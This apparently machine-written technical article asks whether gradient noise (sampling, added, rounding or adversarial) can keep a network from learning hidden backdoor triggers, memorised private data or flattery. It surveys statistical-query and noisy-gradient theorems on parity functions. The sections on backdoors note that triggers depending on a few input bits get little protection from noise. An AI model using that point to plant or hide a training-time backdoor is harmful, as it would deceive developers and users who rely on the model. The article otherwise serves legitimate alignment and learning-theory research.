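# Gradient noise as a way to stop a model learning: what theory and experiment show

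## Where gradient noise comes from and what it might prevent

Gradient descent trains nearly all neural networks. A network has adjustable numbers called weights, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones. The target function is the rule that gives the correct output for each input, and training may or may not recover it. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient, then repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times.

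With unlimited data and exact arithmetic, one step would be

w(t+1) = w(t) − γ · G(w(t))

where w(t) stands for the weights after t steps, γ is the learning rate (the size of the step) and G is the population gradient, the average over the whole distribution of possible examples. For real data nobody can compute G. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, replaces it with the average over a mini-batch of b randomly chosen examples:

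w(t+1) = w(t) − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b

Each g is the gradient of the loss on one example. Large training runs usually use a refinement such as AdamW, which starts from the same mini-batch average but rescales the step separately for each weight.

The gradient in any real training run is the population gradient plus an error. Engineers mostly treat this error as a problem, but it might also keep a model from learning unwanted things, such as a private phone number or a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. If the signal for one of these in the gradient is weaker than the error, the model may never learn it. Whether this works depends on where the error comes from and what the developers want to keep out.

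### Four sources of error

Suppose a model has a single weight, and at the weight's current value 51% of all examples have a gradient of +1 and the other 49% have a gradient of −1. The population gradient is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so the weight should decrease slowly.

Sampling noise is the difference between the mini-batch gradient and the population gradient. The gradient from a single example here has a standard deviation of about 1, and averaging b of them divides that by √b. The typical error is therefore 0.1 for a batch of 100, which is five times the signal, and 0.01 for a batch of 10,000, which is half the signal.

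Developers can add noise deliberately by drawing random numbers, usually Gaussian, and including them in each training step. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, add the noise directly to the weights at the end of each update. Noise of standard deviation s on the weights is equivalent to noise of s/γ on the gradient, where γ is the learning rate. Names for the procedure include noisy gradient descent, gradient Langevin dynamics and, in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025), perturbed gradient descent. The effect of batch size depends on where the noise is added. Noise of 0.05 added to the average gradient stays at 0.05 for any batch size. Noise of 5 added to the sum of the gradients, before dividing by the batch size, becomes 0.05 for a batch of 100 and 0.0005 for a batch of 10,000. Differentially private training,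 which guarantees that no single record has much effect on the model, adds its noise to the sum.

Rounding error arises because computers store gradients with limited precision. Suppose a computer rounds each gradient to the nearest 0.1. An exact gradient of 0.02 then rounds to zero, and the weight never moves. Small batches avoid this because their gradients are noisier. With 100 examples, the mini-batch gradient varies enough to round to −0.1, 0, 0.1 and beyond, and the long-run average of the rounded values stays very close to 0.02. With 10,000 examples, the gradient almost never exceeds 0.05, so about 739 steps in 740 round to zero. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) bases its theory on how batch size and precision interact. Its model rounds each gradient value to a grid, and values near the midpoint between two grid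 points may go either way, whichever is worse for the learner.

A machine can also round at random, sending 0.02 up to 0.1 one time in five and down to zero otherwise. This removes the bias but adds zero-mean noise, with a standard deviation of 0.04 in this example. In *FP4 All the Way* (2025), Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, with random rounding of the gradients. They derived that training becomes much less effective once the typical gradient per weight falls below about √3 times the rounding noise. At that threshold, by their formula, training still makes three quarters of the noise-free progress if the loss curves equally in all directions and the step size is right. In their simulation of a simple quadratic loss, though, noise at twice the critical level stopped convergence. When they raised the precision partway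 through training a 60-million-parameter model, the gap to full-precision training closed immediately.

Adversarial noise is an error of bounded size that an opponent chooses to hinder the learner as much as possible. Ordinary training has no such opponent, but theorists use the idea because a learner that can learn despite the worst error can also learn despite any milder one. The idea also underlies the statistical query model, in which a learner sees only approximate averages. In the example, an opponent allowed an error of up to 0.03 subtracts 0.02 at every step, and no batch size helps.

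| Source of error | Batch of 100 | Batch of 10,000 | Averages out over many steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | 0.1 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Added noise, on the average | 0.05 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Added noise, on the sum | 0.05 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Rounding to the nearest 0.1 | Signal survives on average | Nearly every step rounds to zero | Only with small batches |
| Adversarial, up to 0.03 | Can cancel the signal | Can cancel the signal | No |

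The last column matters most for what follows. If the population gradient stayed at 0.02 for 10,000 steps, the signal would add up to 200, while added noise of 0.05 per step would add up to about 5. Random noise that is larger than the signal at every step can therefore be much smaller than the signal over a whole run. With the opponent, the signal adds up to zero however long the run is.

When a model has many weights and its loss is nearly flat, gradient noise moves the weights in random directions before the signal can accumulate. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) describes SGD in such regions as close to a random walk. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) draws a related contrast between rounding and sampling noise. Gradient descent with rounded gradients gets stuck at its first step when the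 population gradient is tiny, whereas sampling noise keeps the weights moving even when the population gradient is exactly zero, though this movement doesn't guarantee progress.

Language models can learn even when sampling noise is large by this measure. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient noise scale in 433 training runs. The noise scale is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all weights, divided by the squared length of the full gradient. It equals the batch size at which noise and signal are equally strong, which is about 2,500 in the one-weight example. For GPT-style language models, it reached between half a million and a million tokens late in training. Yet well-tuned runs with batches of about 131,000 tokens ended with losses comparable to those of runs with batches sixteen times larger. Late in these small-batch runs, the squared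 noise was roughly four to eight times the squared signal.

Aach and colleagues saw the measure change by nearly a factor of ten with the learning rate, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that it can fall orders of magnitude below the batch size beyond which larger batches stop helping. The measure is therefore a poor guide to choosing a batch size, but it is still good evidence that noise can outweigh signal at each step without preventing learning.

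Sampling noise also differs from added noise in shape. Added Gaussian noise usually has the same strength in every direction and at every step, whereas sampling noise depends on the data, is stronger in some directions than others, and changes as the weights change. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measures sampling noise against the average gradient over a fixed training set. If the loss is zero on every training example, and no loss can be negative, then every single-example gradient is zero and so is the sampling noise. The noise therefore vanishes once a model has memorised its entire training set, which is a weakness in a defence against memorisation.

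### Parity, the standard hard function

Most of the proofs about noise concern one family of target functions. A parity gives 1 if the number of ones in a hidden subset of the input bits is odd, and 0 if it is even. Take four-bit inputs and let the hidden subset be the first and third bits. The input 1011 has ones in both places, an even number, so its parity is 0. The input 1001 has a one in the first place only, so its parity is 1. (Many papers write the bits as +1 and −1 and multiply them, which defines the same functions.)

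This parity and the one on the first and second bits both count the first bit, so that bit doesn't affect whether they agree. They agree exactly when the second and third bits are equal, which happens for two of the four settings of those bits. Each of those two settings occurs with four combinations of the other two bits, so the parities agree on 8 of the 16 inputs.

The same holds for any two different parities on any number of bits. Because their hidden subsets differ, some bit belongs to one subset and not the other. Flipping that bit changes one parity but not the other, so it turns agreement into disagreement and vice versa. This pairs each input where the parities agree with one where they disagree, so they agree on exactly half of the inputs.

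Parities are difficult for a method that improves by small corrections. There are 2ⁿ parities on n bits, and on random inputs, a guess that gets one bit of the subset wrong scores no better than a coin toss or a guess that gets every bit wrong.

Individual examples, however, reveal the subset. The label of 1000 shows whether the first bit is in the subset, the label of 0100 does the same for the second, and four such examples identify the whole subset. With random inputs, each example supplies one linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the standard proof that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear systems, then recovers the subset in polynomial time. Averaging the examples destroys this information. Abbe and Sandon likewise distinguish SGD on single examples, which has access to the details of one sample, from full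 gradient descent, which mixes the samples together.

### Noisy gradients and wrong labels

Gradient noise is an error in the training calculation and can occur even when every label in the data is correct. It's easy to confuse with label noise, which is incorrect labels in the data, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "dog".

Learning parities shows how much label noise and gradient noise differ. Flipping each label with a fixed probability below one half breaks Gaussian elimination, because a single wrong equation can spoil the solution. The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, which Zhao cites for this noisy problem, needs time 2^O(n/log n), far more than any polynomial. Label noise thus makes the problem harder for every method, including those that never compute a gradient, while gradient noise hinders only gradient methods. Abbe and Sandon point out that an exponentially small amount of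 gradient noise is enough to stop full gradient descent from learning parities, whereas the same amount of label noise would most likely not flip a single label.

Wrong or random labels increase sampling noise because they make the gradients from different examples differ more. For linear regression, Ziyin and colleagues showed that label noise of variance σ² adds a term proportional to σ²/b to the variance of the mini-batch gradient, where b is the batch size. With clean labels and no penalty on the size of the weights, the fluctuations die out as training converges.

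### Three kinds of unwanted learning

Noise can only hide something small, and what has to be small differs from case to case.

A backdoor that switches on when a secret set of input bits has an odd sum is hard to learn. Every training example may carry evidence about it, so rarity offers no protection. For noise to prevent learning, the part of the population gradient that depends on which function is the target must be small. Abbe and Sandon measure this for a family of functions with cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the family. For parities on n bits it is 2⁻ⁿ, because two random draws are the same function with that probability and are otherwise uncorrelated. At 100 bits that is less than one part in 10³⁰.

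A fact found in few records is nearly the opposite case. If one document contains somebody's phone number, its gradient may be large and push the model directly toward learning the number, but it is averaged with the gradients of the other documents in the batch. If training caps each example's gradient at length 1, a record in a batch of 1,000 moves the average by at most 0.001, and added noise of 0.05 in that direction is fifty times larger. For the noise to prevent learning, the most that one record can contribute to an update, relative to the added noise, must be small even when accumulated over all the steps in which the record appears. Copies weaken this protection because a number that occurs in 500 documents can contribute 500 times as much.

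The third case is a behaviour that many examples support. Suppose 5% of the conversations in a training set reward flattery, each with a gradient of 1 in the same direction. Together they contribute 0.05 to the population gradient at any batch size. By the arithmetic used earlier, added noise would need a standard deviation of at least 5 per step, a hundred times the signal, to hide that contribution for 10,000 steps. Noise that strong would also hide every useful skill with a gradient of 0.05 or less. Noise could block the flattery and spare what the model is supposed to learn only if flattery's share of the population gradient were comparatively small, and nothing in this case makes it small.

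A planted behaviour can belong to either of the last two cases, depending on how many poisoned examples the attacker inserts. It can also be a hard function if its trigger is a parity or something similar.

### Why alignment researchers ask about noise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sets out open problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, in a research agenda. Some of these problems concern what training puts into a model. AISI's *Learning Theory* asks what role mini-batch noise plays in SGD, whether it is "essential for exploration or mere computational convenience", and refers readers to the work of Ziyin and colleagues. It also asks whether a theory of training could predict if a run will recover or diverge after a disturbance such as corrupted data or adversarial gradients, a question on which AISI knew of no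 prior work. Finally, it asks for the smallest set of training data whose removal would suppress a given harmful capability, which bears directly on the difference between few training records and many.

The agenda's rationale is that developers who could forecast harmful tendencies during training could intervene before the money is spent and the harm done, instead of waiting to evaluate the finished model. One of the first projects AISI funded will examine whether more predictable training can be steered towards aligned solutions. Neither the agenda nor this project proposes noise as a safety measure.

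The phrase "adversarial gradients" also covers two opposite situations. In a security setting, the opponent corrupts data or gradients to make a model learn something. In the proofs about hard functions, the opponent corrupts gradients to stop a model from learning something. A developer who hopes that noise will keep a backdoor out has the same goal, but the opponent in the proofs knows the target function and can exactly cancel its effect on the gradients, while a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor is can only add random noise.

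## Proofs that adversarial noise hides hard functions

The most general proofs that noise can stop learning assume adversarial noise, in which an opponent picks each error. They cover any learner that uses its data only through averages, which includes gradient descent on networks of any design.

### Learning from averages alone

In the 1990s the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model. The learner in this model never sees an individual example. It chooses a function q of an input x and its label y, with values between −1 and 1, and asks for the average of q over all possible examples. The reply r may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ:

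|r − E[q(x, y)]| ≤ τ

where E stands for the average. The learner may base each query on the earlier replies. It succeeds only if it ends with a good predictor whatever replies it gets within the tolerance. As Misiakiewicz (2025), in *A Short Tutorial on the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning*, points out, this is a more pessimistic kind of noise than random sampling produces.

Kearns wanted algorithms that could cope with wrong labels. *Learning with Classification Noise*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, shows why averages help. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when certain input bits are all 1. The classic algorithm starts by treating every bit as relevant, and drops a bit if it is 0 in any example labelled 1. A single wrong label can therefore make it drop a relevant bit. The SQ version measures how often the bit is 0 while the label is 1, and drops the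 bit only if this is common. Wrong labels distort such averages in a predictable way. If coin tosses replace a random fifth of the labels, a correlation of 0.5 between the label and some function of the input shrinks to 0.4, and dividing by 0.8 restores it.

Estimating one average from real data to within a tolerance τ takes on the order of 1/τ² examples, so a tolerance of one in a million takes roughly 10¹².

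### A gradient is a list of queries

The population gradient is itself an average. For the squared loss (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the network's output, the slope of the loss with respect to one weight w is

2 · E[f(x) · ∂f/∂w] − 2 · E[y · ∂f/∂w]

The first average doesn't involve the labels, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it on its own. All the information about the target function is in the second average, which is the correlation between the label and ∂f/∂w. Training a network with p weights for T steps therefore takes pT queries. A query's values must stay between −1 and 1, so the learner has to rescale ∂f/∂w. If ∂f/∂w can reach 50, an error of 0.001 in the second average corresponds to a tolerance of 0.00002.

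Other loss functions fit the same pattern when there are only two labels, +1 and −1. Misiakiewicz splits any query into two parts:

q(x, y) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + ½ · y · [q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]

The first part again does not depend on the label, and the second is the label times a function of the input. Any limit on what can be learned from correlations therefore applies to every loss function and to every optimiser that uses the data only through such gradients, including AdamW. Zhao presents the counting argument below only as intuition for the full theorem, because queries in general need not be correlations. For parities on a known input distribution, this split reduces general queries to correlations, so the counting argument covers them too.

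### Counting the parities that one query can detect

Suppose the inputs are random 100-bit strings and each label is the parity of a hidden subset of the bits, written as +1 or −1. If the subset contains any bit beyond the first 20, a query that uses only those 20 has exactly zero correlation with the label, because the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever their values. The query can detect only the 2²⁰ parities, about a million, that lie entirely within the first 20 bits. A query that uses all 100 bits can be sensitive to more parities, but only by correlating more weakly with each.

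A version of Pythagoras's theorem makes this exact. Let g(x) be the function that the learner correlates with the label, with values between −1 and 1, and let c_S be its correlation with the parity on the subset S. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so their correlation is zero. They behave like perpendicular axes, and there are as many of them (2ⁿ) as there are inputs, so they span every function on n bits. The numbers c_S are the coordinates of g along these axes, and their squares add up to its squared length:

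Σ c_S² = E[g(x)²] ≤ 1

For example, the majority vote of three bits agrees with each single bit on 6 of the 8 inputs, a correlation of ½. It agrees with the parity of all three bits on 2 of the 8, a correlation of −½, and has zero correlation with the other four parities. The squares of the four nonzero correlations are ¼ each, so they add up to the full total of 1.

If the squared correlations sum to at most 1, at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ in absolute value. If the target is any other parity, the opponent is allowed to reply zero and does so. The learner can then rule out only the few parities that would have forced a different reply.

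Choosing each query based on earlier replies doesn't help the learner. As long as every reply is zero, the replies can't change which query comes next, so the whole sequence is fixed in advance. After Q queries, the learner has ruled out at most Q/τ² parities. All the remaining parities produce the same replies and so the same final predictor. The budget also limits how many parities that predictor can match. With τ at one in a million, it can agree with at most 10¹² parities on more than 50.00005% of inputs.

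There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ parities on 100 bits. At a tolerance of one in a million, each query tests at most 10¹² of them, so testing half takes more than 6 × 10¹⁷ queries.

| Tolerance | Most parities that one query can detect | Queries needed to cover half of the 100-bit parities |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁶ | 6 × 10²³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10¹² | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10³⁰ | 1 |

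The last row shows that the argument no longer rules out anything for 100-bit inputs once the tolerance approaches 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Standard 64-bit arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so rounding error alone would barely be large enough to serve as the adversarial noise, although estimating an average that precisely from data would take around 10³⁰ examples. The threshold shrinks quickly as inputs get longer, and for 300 bits it is below 10⁻⁴⁵.

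With coarser arithmetic, rounding can have most of the effect of the opponent's noise. Rounding a correlation to the nearest multiple of 2τ gives zero whenever the correlation is smaller than τ. But a full gradient value also includes a part that doesn't depend on the labels, and if that part is very close to a rounding boundary, even a tiny correlation can change the rounded value.

### Statistical dimension, and why short triggers get little protection

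The same counting argument works for families whose members are only nearly uncorrelated. The statistical dimension of a family is the largest N such that the family contains N functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/N in absolute value. For parities on n bits it is 2ⁿ. If the N functions have pairwise correlations of at most ε, Misiakiewicz shows that one query eliminates at most 1/(τ² − ε) functions, and that a learner with too few queries does hardly better than always outputting zero.

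Sparse parities, whose hidden subset contains only a few bits, have a much smaller dimension. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 bits out of 100, so at a tolerance of one in a thousand the bound allows a single query to detect all of them. For 10 bits out of 100 there are 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets. Covering half of these takes nearly 9 million queries at a tolerance of one in a thousand, but the bound drops to 9 at one in a million. The argument therefore doesn't show that noise would stop an attacker who wants a trigger that depends on three or four bits of the input, unless the errors in the gradient are very large.

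Families of functions that look easy to learn can still contain many parities. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, and a tree with about n leaves can compute any parity on log₂(n) bits. There are too many such parities for any learner with a polynomial number of queries and a reasonable tolerance, so no SQ learner can efficiently learn all small decision trees. *Learning with Classification Noise* attributes this to "informational, not computational, reasons", meaning that the replies to the queries don't contain enough information, however much computing power the learner has.

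Small neural networks have the same problem. A two-layer network with k neurons can compute any parity on k bits, because the parity depends only on how many of the k bits are 1, and the network's output can zigzag between +1 and −1 as this number rises. So even when a network is large enough to represent the target, gradient training may not find it.

Zhao describes a version for Gaussian inputs instead of bits. Each target is a network with m neurons that depends on a hidden set of about log₂(m) of the d inputs. Its output weights are +1 or −1, arranged like a parity, so that networks with different hidden sets are exactly uncorrelated. Learning them from correlations takes either d^Ω(log m) queries or a tolerance of d^−Ω(log m), where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. This result is narrower than the one for parities because the labels are real numbers, and a general SQ learner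 could also query the square of the label, which does not appear in the gradient of the squared loss.

### How little the gradient depends on the target

If each weight counts as a separate query, training a network with a billion weights uses a billion queries per step, so 6 × 10¹⁷ queries would take only about 600 million steps. Treating the gradient as a single object can give a much stronger bound.

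Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, asked how much the population gradient changes when the target function changes and the weights stay put. Let H be a family of |H| target functions, each with an average square of at most 1 and any two of them uncorrelated. Let G² be an upper bound on the average squared length of the vector of slopes ∂f/∂w, taken over all the weights. Then, for a target drawn at random from H,

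variance of the population gradient ≤ G² / |H|

This variance is across targets, not across mini-batches. The theorem holds for any architecture and any setting of the weights, with the squared loss and with common classification losses. A deeper or wider network helps only by raising G.

For the squared loss, the gradient depends on the target h only through the correlation between h and ∂f/∂w. By the same bound as before, the squares of these correlations, summed over all targets in H, are at most the average square of ∂f/∂w. Dividing by |H| bounds the average over targets, and summing over the weights gives the bound G²/|H|.

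For parities on 100 bits, the variance is at most G²/2¹⁰⁰, so the gradient for one hidden subset typically differs from the average over all subsets by less than G/10¹⁵.

Suppose the opponent can shift the whole gradient by a distance of up to ε, and returns the average gradient over all targets whenever that limit allows. The limit allows this for all but G²/ε² of the targets. If G is 1 and ε is one in a million, each step again tests at most 10¹² parities, however many weights the network has. Covering half the parities then takes 6 × 10¹⁷ steps instead of 600 million. But if each of a billion weights has a slope of about 1, G² is a billion and the bound falls back to 600 million steps.

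These theorems concern a target drawn at random from a large family. They can't cover a single known target, because a developer could build the answer into the starting weights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the input bits, but in their training runs on random parities, accuracy stayed at chance for inputs of around 30 bits or more. Even a complex backdoor is therefore hard to learn in this sense only if the network and its starting weights carry no hint of which function it is.

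### Periodic functions

Parities on random bits are an artificial problem, but *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) shows that the difficulty persists when the inputs are vectors of d real numbers from a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian. The target takes a weighted sum of these numbers, with a hidden weight vector v, and applies a periodic function such as a cosine. A two-layer network can represent or closely approximate such targets on any bounded region.

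If the inputs are Gaussian and v has length 2r and a random direction, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most of order exp(−c · min(d, r²)), where c is a constant and d is the number of inputs. This bound is tiny when there are many inputs and the target oscillates rapidly.

In one simple example, the learner fails because almost the whole loss landscape is flat. The target is cos(2π v·x), the inputs are standard Gaussian, and the learner adjusts w in cos(2π w·x). Away from the origin, the loss is about 1 nearly everywhere, and it falls to 0 only at v and −v. At a distance δ from v, the loss is lower than the plateau by exp(−2π²δ²), which is about 3 parts in a billion at a distance of 1 and 5 × 10⁻³⁵ at a distance of 2. The landscape has no false minima. In two dimensions, Shamir found only three points with zero slope: a peak at the origin and the two correct answers.

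Some optimisers enlarge small gradients by rescaling them, but this enlarges the error too. Rescaling would help only with extremely precise gradients.

Shamir extends the bound on the gradient at one point to a whole training run, in which each step depends on the last, by setting the size of the opponent's error, ε, so that ε³ equals the variance bound. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. Here it shows that the chance that a random target's gradient differs from the average by more than ε is at most ε³/ε², or ε. Over p/ε steps, the chance that this ever happens is at most p. If it never happens, the opponent can return the average gradient at every step, and the trained model is then the same whatever the target was.

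For 100-bit parities with G equal to 1, the same calculation gives an error size of the cube root of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹¹. An opponent with errors of that size can make the outcome of 100 million training steps independent of the hidden subset, with a probability of about 99%.

Shamir proved the result for periodic functions only for gradient-based methods, and left for later research whether it extends to arbitrary statistical queries.

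### What individual examples give away

These bounds do not apply if the learner can see individual examples with correct labels. For a 100-bit parity, 120 random examples determine the subset with a failure probability below one in a million, and Gaussian elimination then finds it in around a million elementary operations. The query learner needs more than 6 × 10¹⁷ averages for the same task.

For the same reason, the bounds limit how much of a parity gets into the weights through inexact gradients, not what a trained model can work out. A language model that can write and run code could still solve a parity by running Gaussian elimination on examples in its prompt.

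Wrong labels make the problem harder, but it is still solvable at this size. If one label in ten is wrong, a random batch of 100 equations is free of errors about once in 38,000 tries. A learner can solve batch after batch and test each answer on fresh examples, where the right subset matches 90% of the labels and a wrong one about half. An ordinary computer can do this quickly. With 1,000 bits, the chance of an error-free batch falls to about 10⁻⁴⁶, so the method is no longer practical.

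The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm does better on long inputs. It finds pairs of examples that have identical values in some block of bits and adds them modulo 2, which cancels the block. Repeating this leaves equations that involve a single bit of the subset. Errors accumulate with each addition, so with 10% of labels wrong, the sum of eight labels is right only 58% of the time. Balancing the size of the blocks against the number of additions gives a running time of 2^O(n/log n).

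This is faster than the 2^Ω(n) that the query bound implies, so that bound can't be why parities with wrong labels are hard. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman used this gap to separate the two kinds of difficulty. If the hidden subset lies within the first log n · log log n bits, their algorithm runs in polynomial time despite the wrong labels, while any SQ learner needs more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial.

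### Theorems and conjectures in late 2026

The query bounds are theorems that don't depend on any unproved assumption, but nobody has proved that parities are hard to learn when some labels are wrong. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, the central open question of computer science, because anyone can quickly check a proposed subset against the examples.

The evidence for the conjecture is mostly that people have tried and failed to disprove it. *On Learning Parities with Dependent Noise* (2024) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known "despite intense interest". *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (September 2026) describes the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm and a variant by Lyubashevsky that needs only slightly more than n examples but takes longer, 2^O(n/log log n) time. The paper's own advance is in certifying that a system of equations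 has no good solution, which doesn't speed up finding hidden subsets.

Cryptographers would like stronger evidence that random noisy parities are hard to solve, such as a proof that solving them would also solve the hardest cases of some established problem. According to *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026), existing proofs of this kind fall well short of what public-key encryption needs. One starts from a problem with an error rate of about log²n/n, barely above the log n/n rate at which a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

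A related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that one of their AI models had disproved it. OpenAI published its proof with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) explains that the refutation doesn't show that P equals NP.

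The refutation does not affect the query bounds, and neither would a proof that P equals NP. The bounds are on the number of replies and hold even if the learner has unlimited computation between replies, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not help it.

Parity with wrong labels has no such guarantee. The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm already solves it in less than fully exponential time, and new algorithmic methods could still make it easier. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote from Smart's prompts, adapts the methods behind the refutation to a relative of noisy parity that uses arithmetic modulo a larger number. The attack isn't practical, and it works only if a theorem from the new preprints holds. It also relies on a compact encoding of the equations. Encoding n ordinary parity equations in n unknowns directly takes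 about n²/2 terms, and at that size, by the same running-time formula, the attack would be slower than trying every subset.

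## Proofs that random noise hides hard functions

Unlike the opponent in the previous proofs, random noise can't cancel a weak signal exactly at every step, and it partly averages out over a long run. A proof for random noise therefore has to show that the target's effect on the weights stays hidden even after building up over all of training. *On the universality of deep learning*, by Abbe and Sandon, gives such a proof for gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. The proof also covers mini-batches, which the statistical query bounds leave out.

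### The bound and its terms

Each training step in the theorem uses m fresh examples. It cuts off every gradient value at −A and A, averages over the examples, moves the weights, and then adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each weight. The target is a random member of a family of functions whose outputs are +1 and −1 about equally often. The designer may choose any architecture and any starting weights, but without knowing which member of the family is the target. After T steps, the network labels a new input correctly with a probability of at most

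½ + (1/σ) · JF · (1/m + CP)^(1/4)

CP is the family's cross-predictability, defined earlier. As a formula:

CP = E[(E[F(x) · F′(x)])²]

The inner average is over inputs x, and the outer one is over two functions, F and F′, drawn independently at random from the family. CP is 1 for a family with a single member and 2⁻ⁿ for the parities on n bits.

The 1/m term accounts for chance agreement within a batch. Two unrelated functions might agree on 55 of 100 examples by luck, and their squared correlation on m random examples averages 1/m, so it is always 1 on a single example.

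JF is the junk flow. It measures how far the gradients would push the weights if every label were a coin toss:

JF = Σ (E[‖γ · g‖²])^½

Here γ is the learning rate, g is the gradient on one randomly labelled example, and the sum is over the T steps of training on random labels. The junk flow therefore depends on the network and the inputs but not on the target. In a network with p weights, every gradient has norm at most A√p, so JF is at most γ · T · A · √p. Abbe and Sandon (2023) rename it the null-flow in *Polynomial-time universality and limitations of deep learning*.

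The formula takes the length of each example's gradient before averaging. The longer 2020 version of the paper, by Abbe and Sandon, instead defines the junk flow with the length of the average gradient, which can't be right. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) points out that for the commonly used correlation loss, the average gradient on random labels is zero. The junk flow would then be zero too, and the theorem would rule out learning anything.

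Abbe and Sandon argue that the theorem needs all of its restrictions. With unlimited weights, a designer could build a separate part of the network for every possible target. With unlimited steps, the weights might drift at random until they came close to the target. A huge learning rate or gradient range could make up for a tiny signal. Without noise, a designer could choose starting weights that make tiny early changes grow over time.

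### Comparing two runs

The proof compares the real run with a second run that has the same starting weights and inputs, but labels chosen by coin toss. The second network can't do better than chance. The real network can beat chance by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the two networks' final weights, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event in the two runs. If the distance is 0.01, the real network's accuracy is at most 51%.

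Suppose both runs are at the same weights and take one step. Their updates differ by a vector of length d, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each. The total variation distance between the distributions of the new weights is at most d/(2σ). For example, if σ is 0.001 and d is 0.00001, the distance is at most 0.005.

The two updates differ only because the gradient correlates with the true labels on the batch. If the possible targets are nearly uncorrelated with each other, a given gradient can correlate strongly with only a few of them. The average of d over targets is therefore at most the product of the learning rate, the typical gradient length on random labels, and (1/m + CP)^(1/4).

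Later steps can't make earlier differences easier to detect, because both runs go through the same noisy procedure. The distance after T steps is therefore at most the sum of each step's contribution. The sum of the lengths is called the junk flow.

This sum probably overstates how much the learner can learn, because the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the ratio of a steady signal to independent noise grows only with the square root of that number.

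### A worked example

Take a network with 10⁸ weights, a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient range of 1 and a million steps. The junk flow is at most

0.01 × 10⁶ × 1 × √(10⁸) = 10⁸

With noise of 0.001 on each weight, JF/σ is at most 10¹¹. For parities on 200 bits with full gradients, CP is 2⁻²⁰⁰ and its fourth root is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying this by 10¹¹ gives an advantage over guessing of at most 0.00009.

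Noise of 0.001 is a tenth of the largest update a weight can receive in one step, but over a million steps it moves each weight by about 1. Networks usually start with much smaller weights, around 0.01 in a layer that takes 10,000 inputs. Unless something kept pulling the weights back, this noise would probably ruin the network for every purpose. Noise of 0.00001 would limit the drift to about 0.01 but raise the bound on the advantage to 0.009.

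The batch size matters far more. With a million examples per batch, 1/m is much larger than CP, and the fourth root of 10⁻⁶ is about 0.03. The bound on the advantage becomes 3 × 10⁹, which is uninformative because no advantage can exceed 0.5. Getting the bound below 0.01 would take more than 10⁵² examples per batch.

The theorem about noise preventing learning is weaker for smaller batches, even though they have more sampling noise. Sampling noise comes from real examples with correct labels, which can be used to identify a parity unless averaging cancels their details. Abbe and Sandon also show that SGD on single examples can learn parities from specially designed starting weights, so the weaker guarantee isn't just a flaw in the proof.

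### Exponentially small noise is enough for parities

For parities, the counting argument from the statistical query proofs gives a tighter bound on how much the two updates differ, which replaces the fourth root in the theorem with a square root. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) states the batch version, with (CP + 1/m)^(1/2).

The following limits on the advantage use the settings of the worked example, including noise of 0.001.

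| Target | Batch | General theorem | Parity version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity on 200 bits | All inputs | 0.00009 | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Parity on 100 bits | All inputs | No limit | 0.00009 |
| Parity of 14 bits out of 1,000 | All inputs | No limit | 0.00003 |
| Parity of 9 bits out of 1,000 | All inputs | No limit | No limit |
| Parity on 200 bits | 1 million | No limit | No limit |

For 200 bits and full gradients, the noise could be as small as about 10⁻¹⁸ and still keep the advantage below 0.0001. Noise that small is too weak to affect anything else the network learns.

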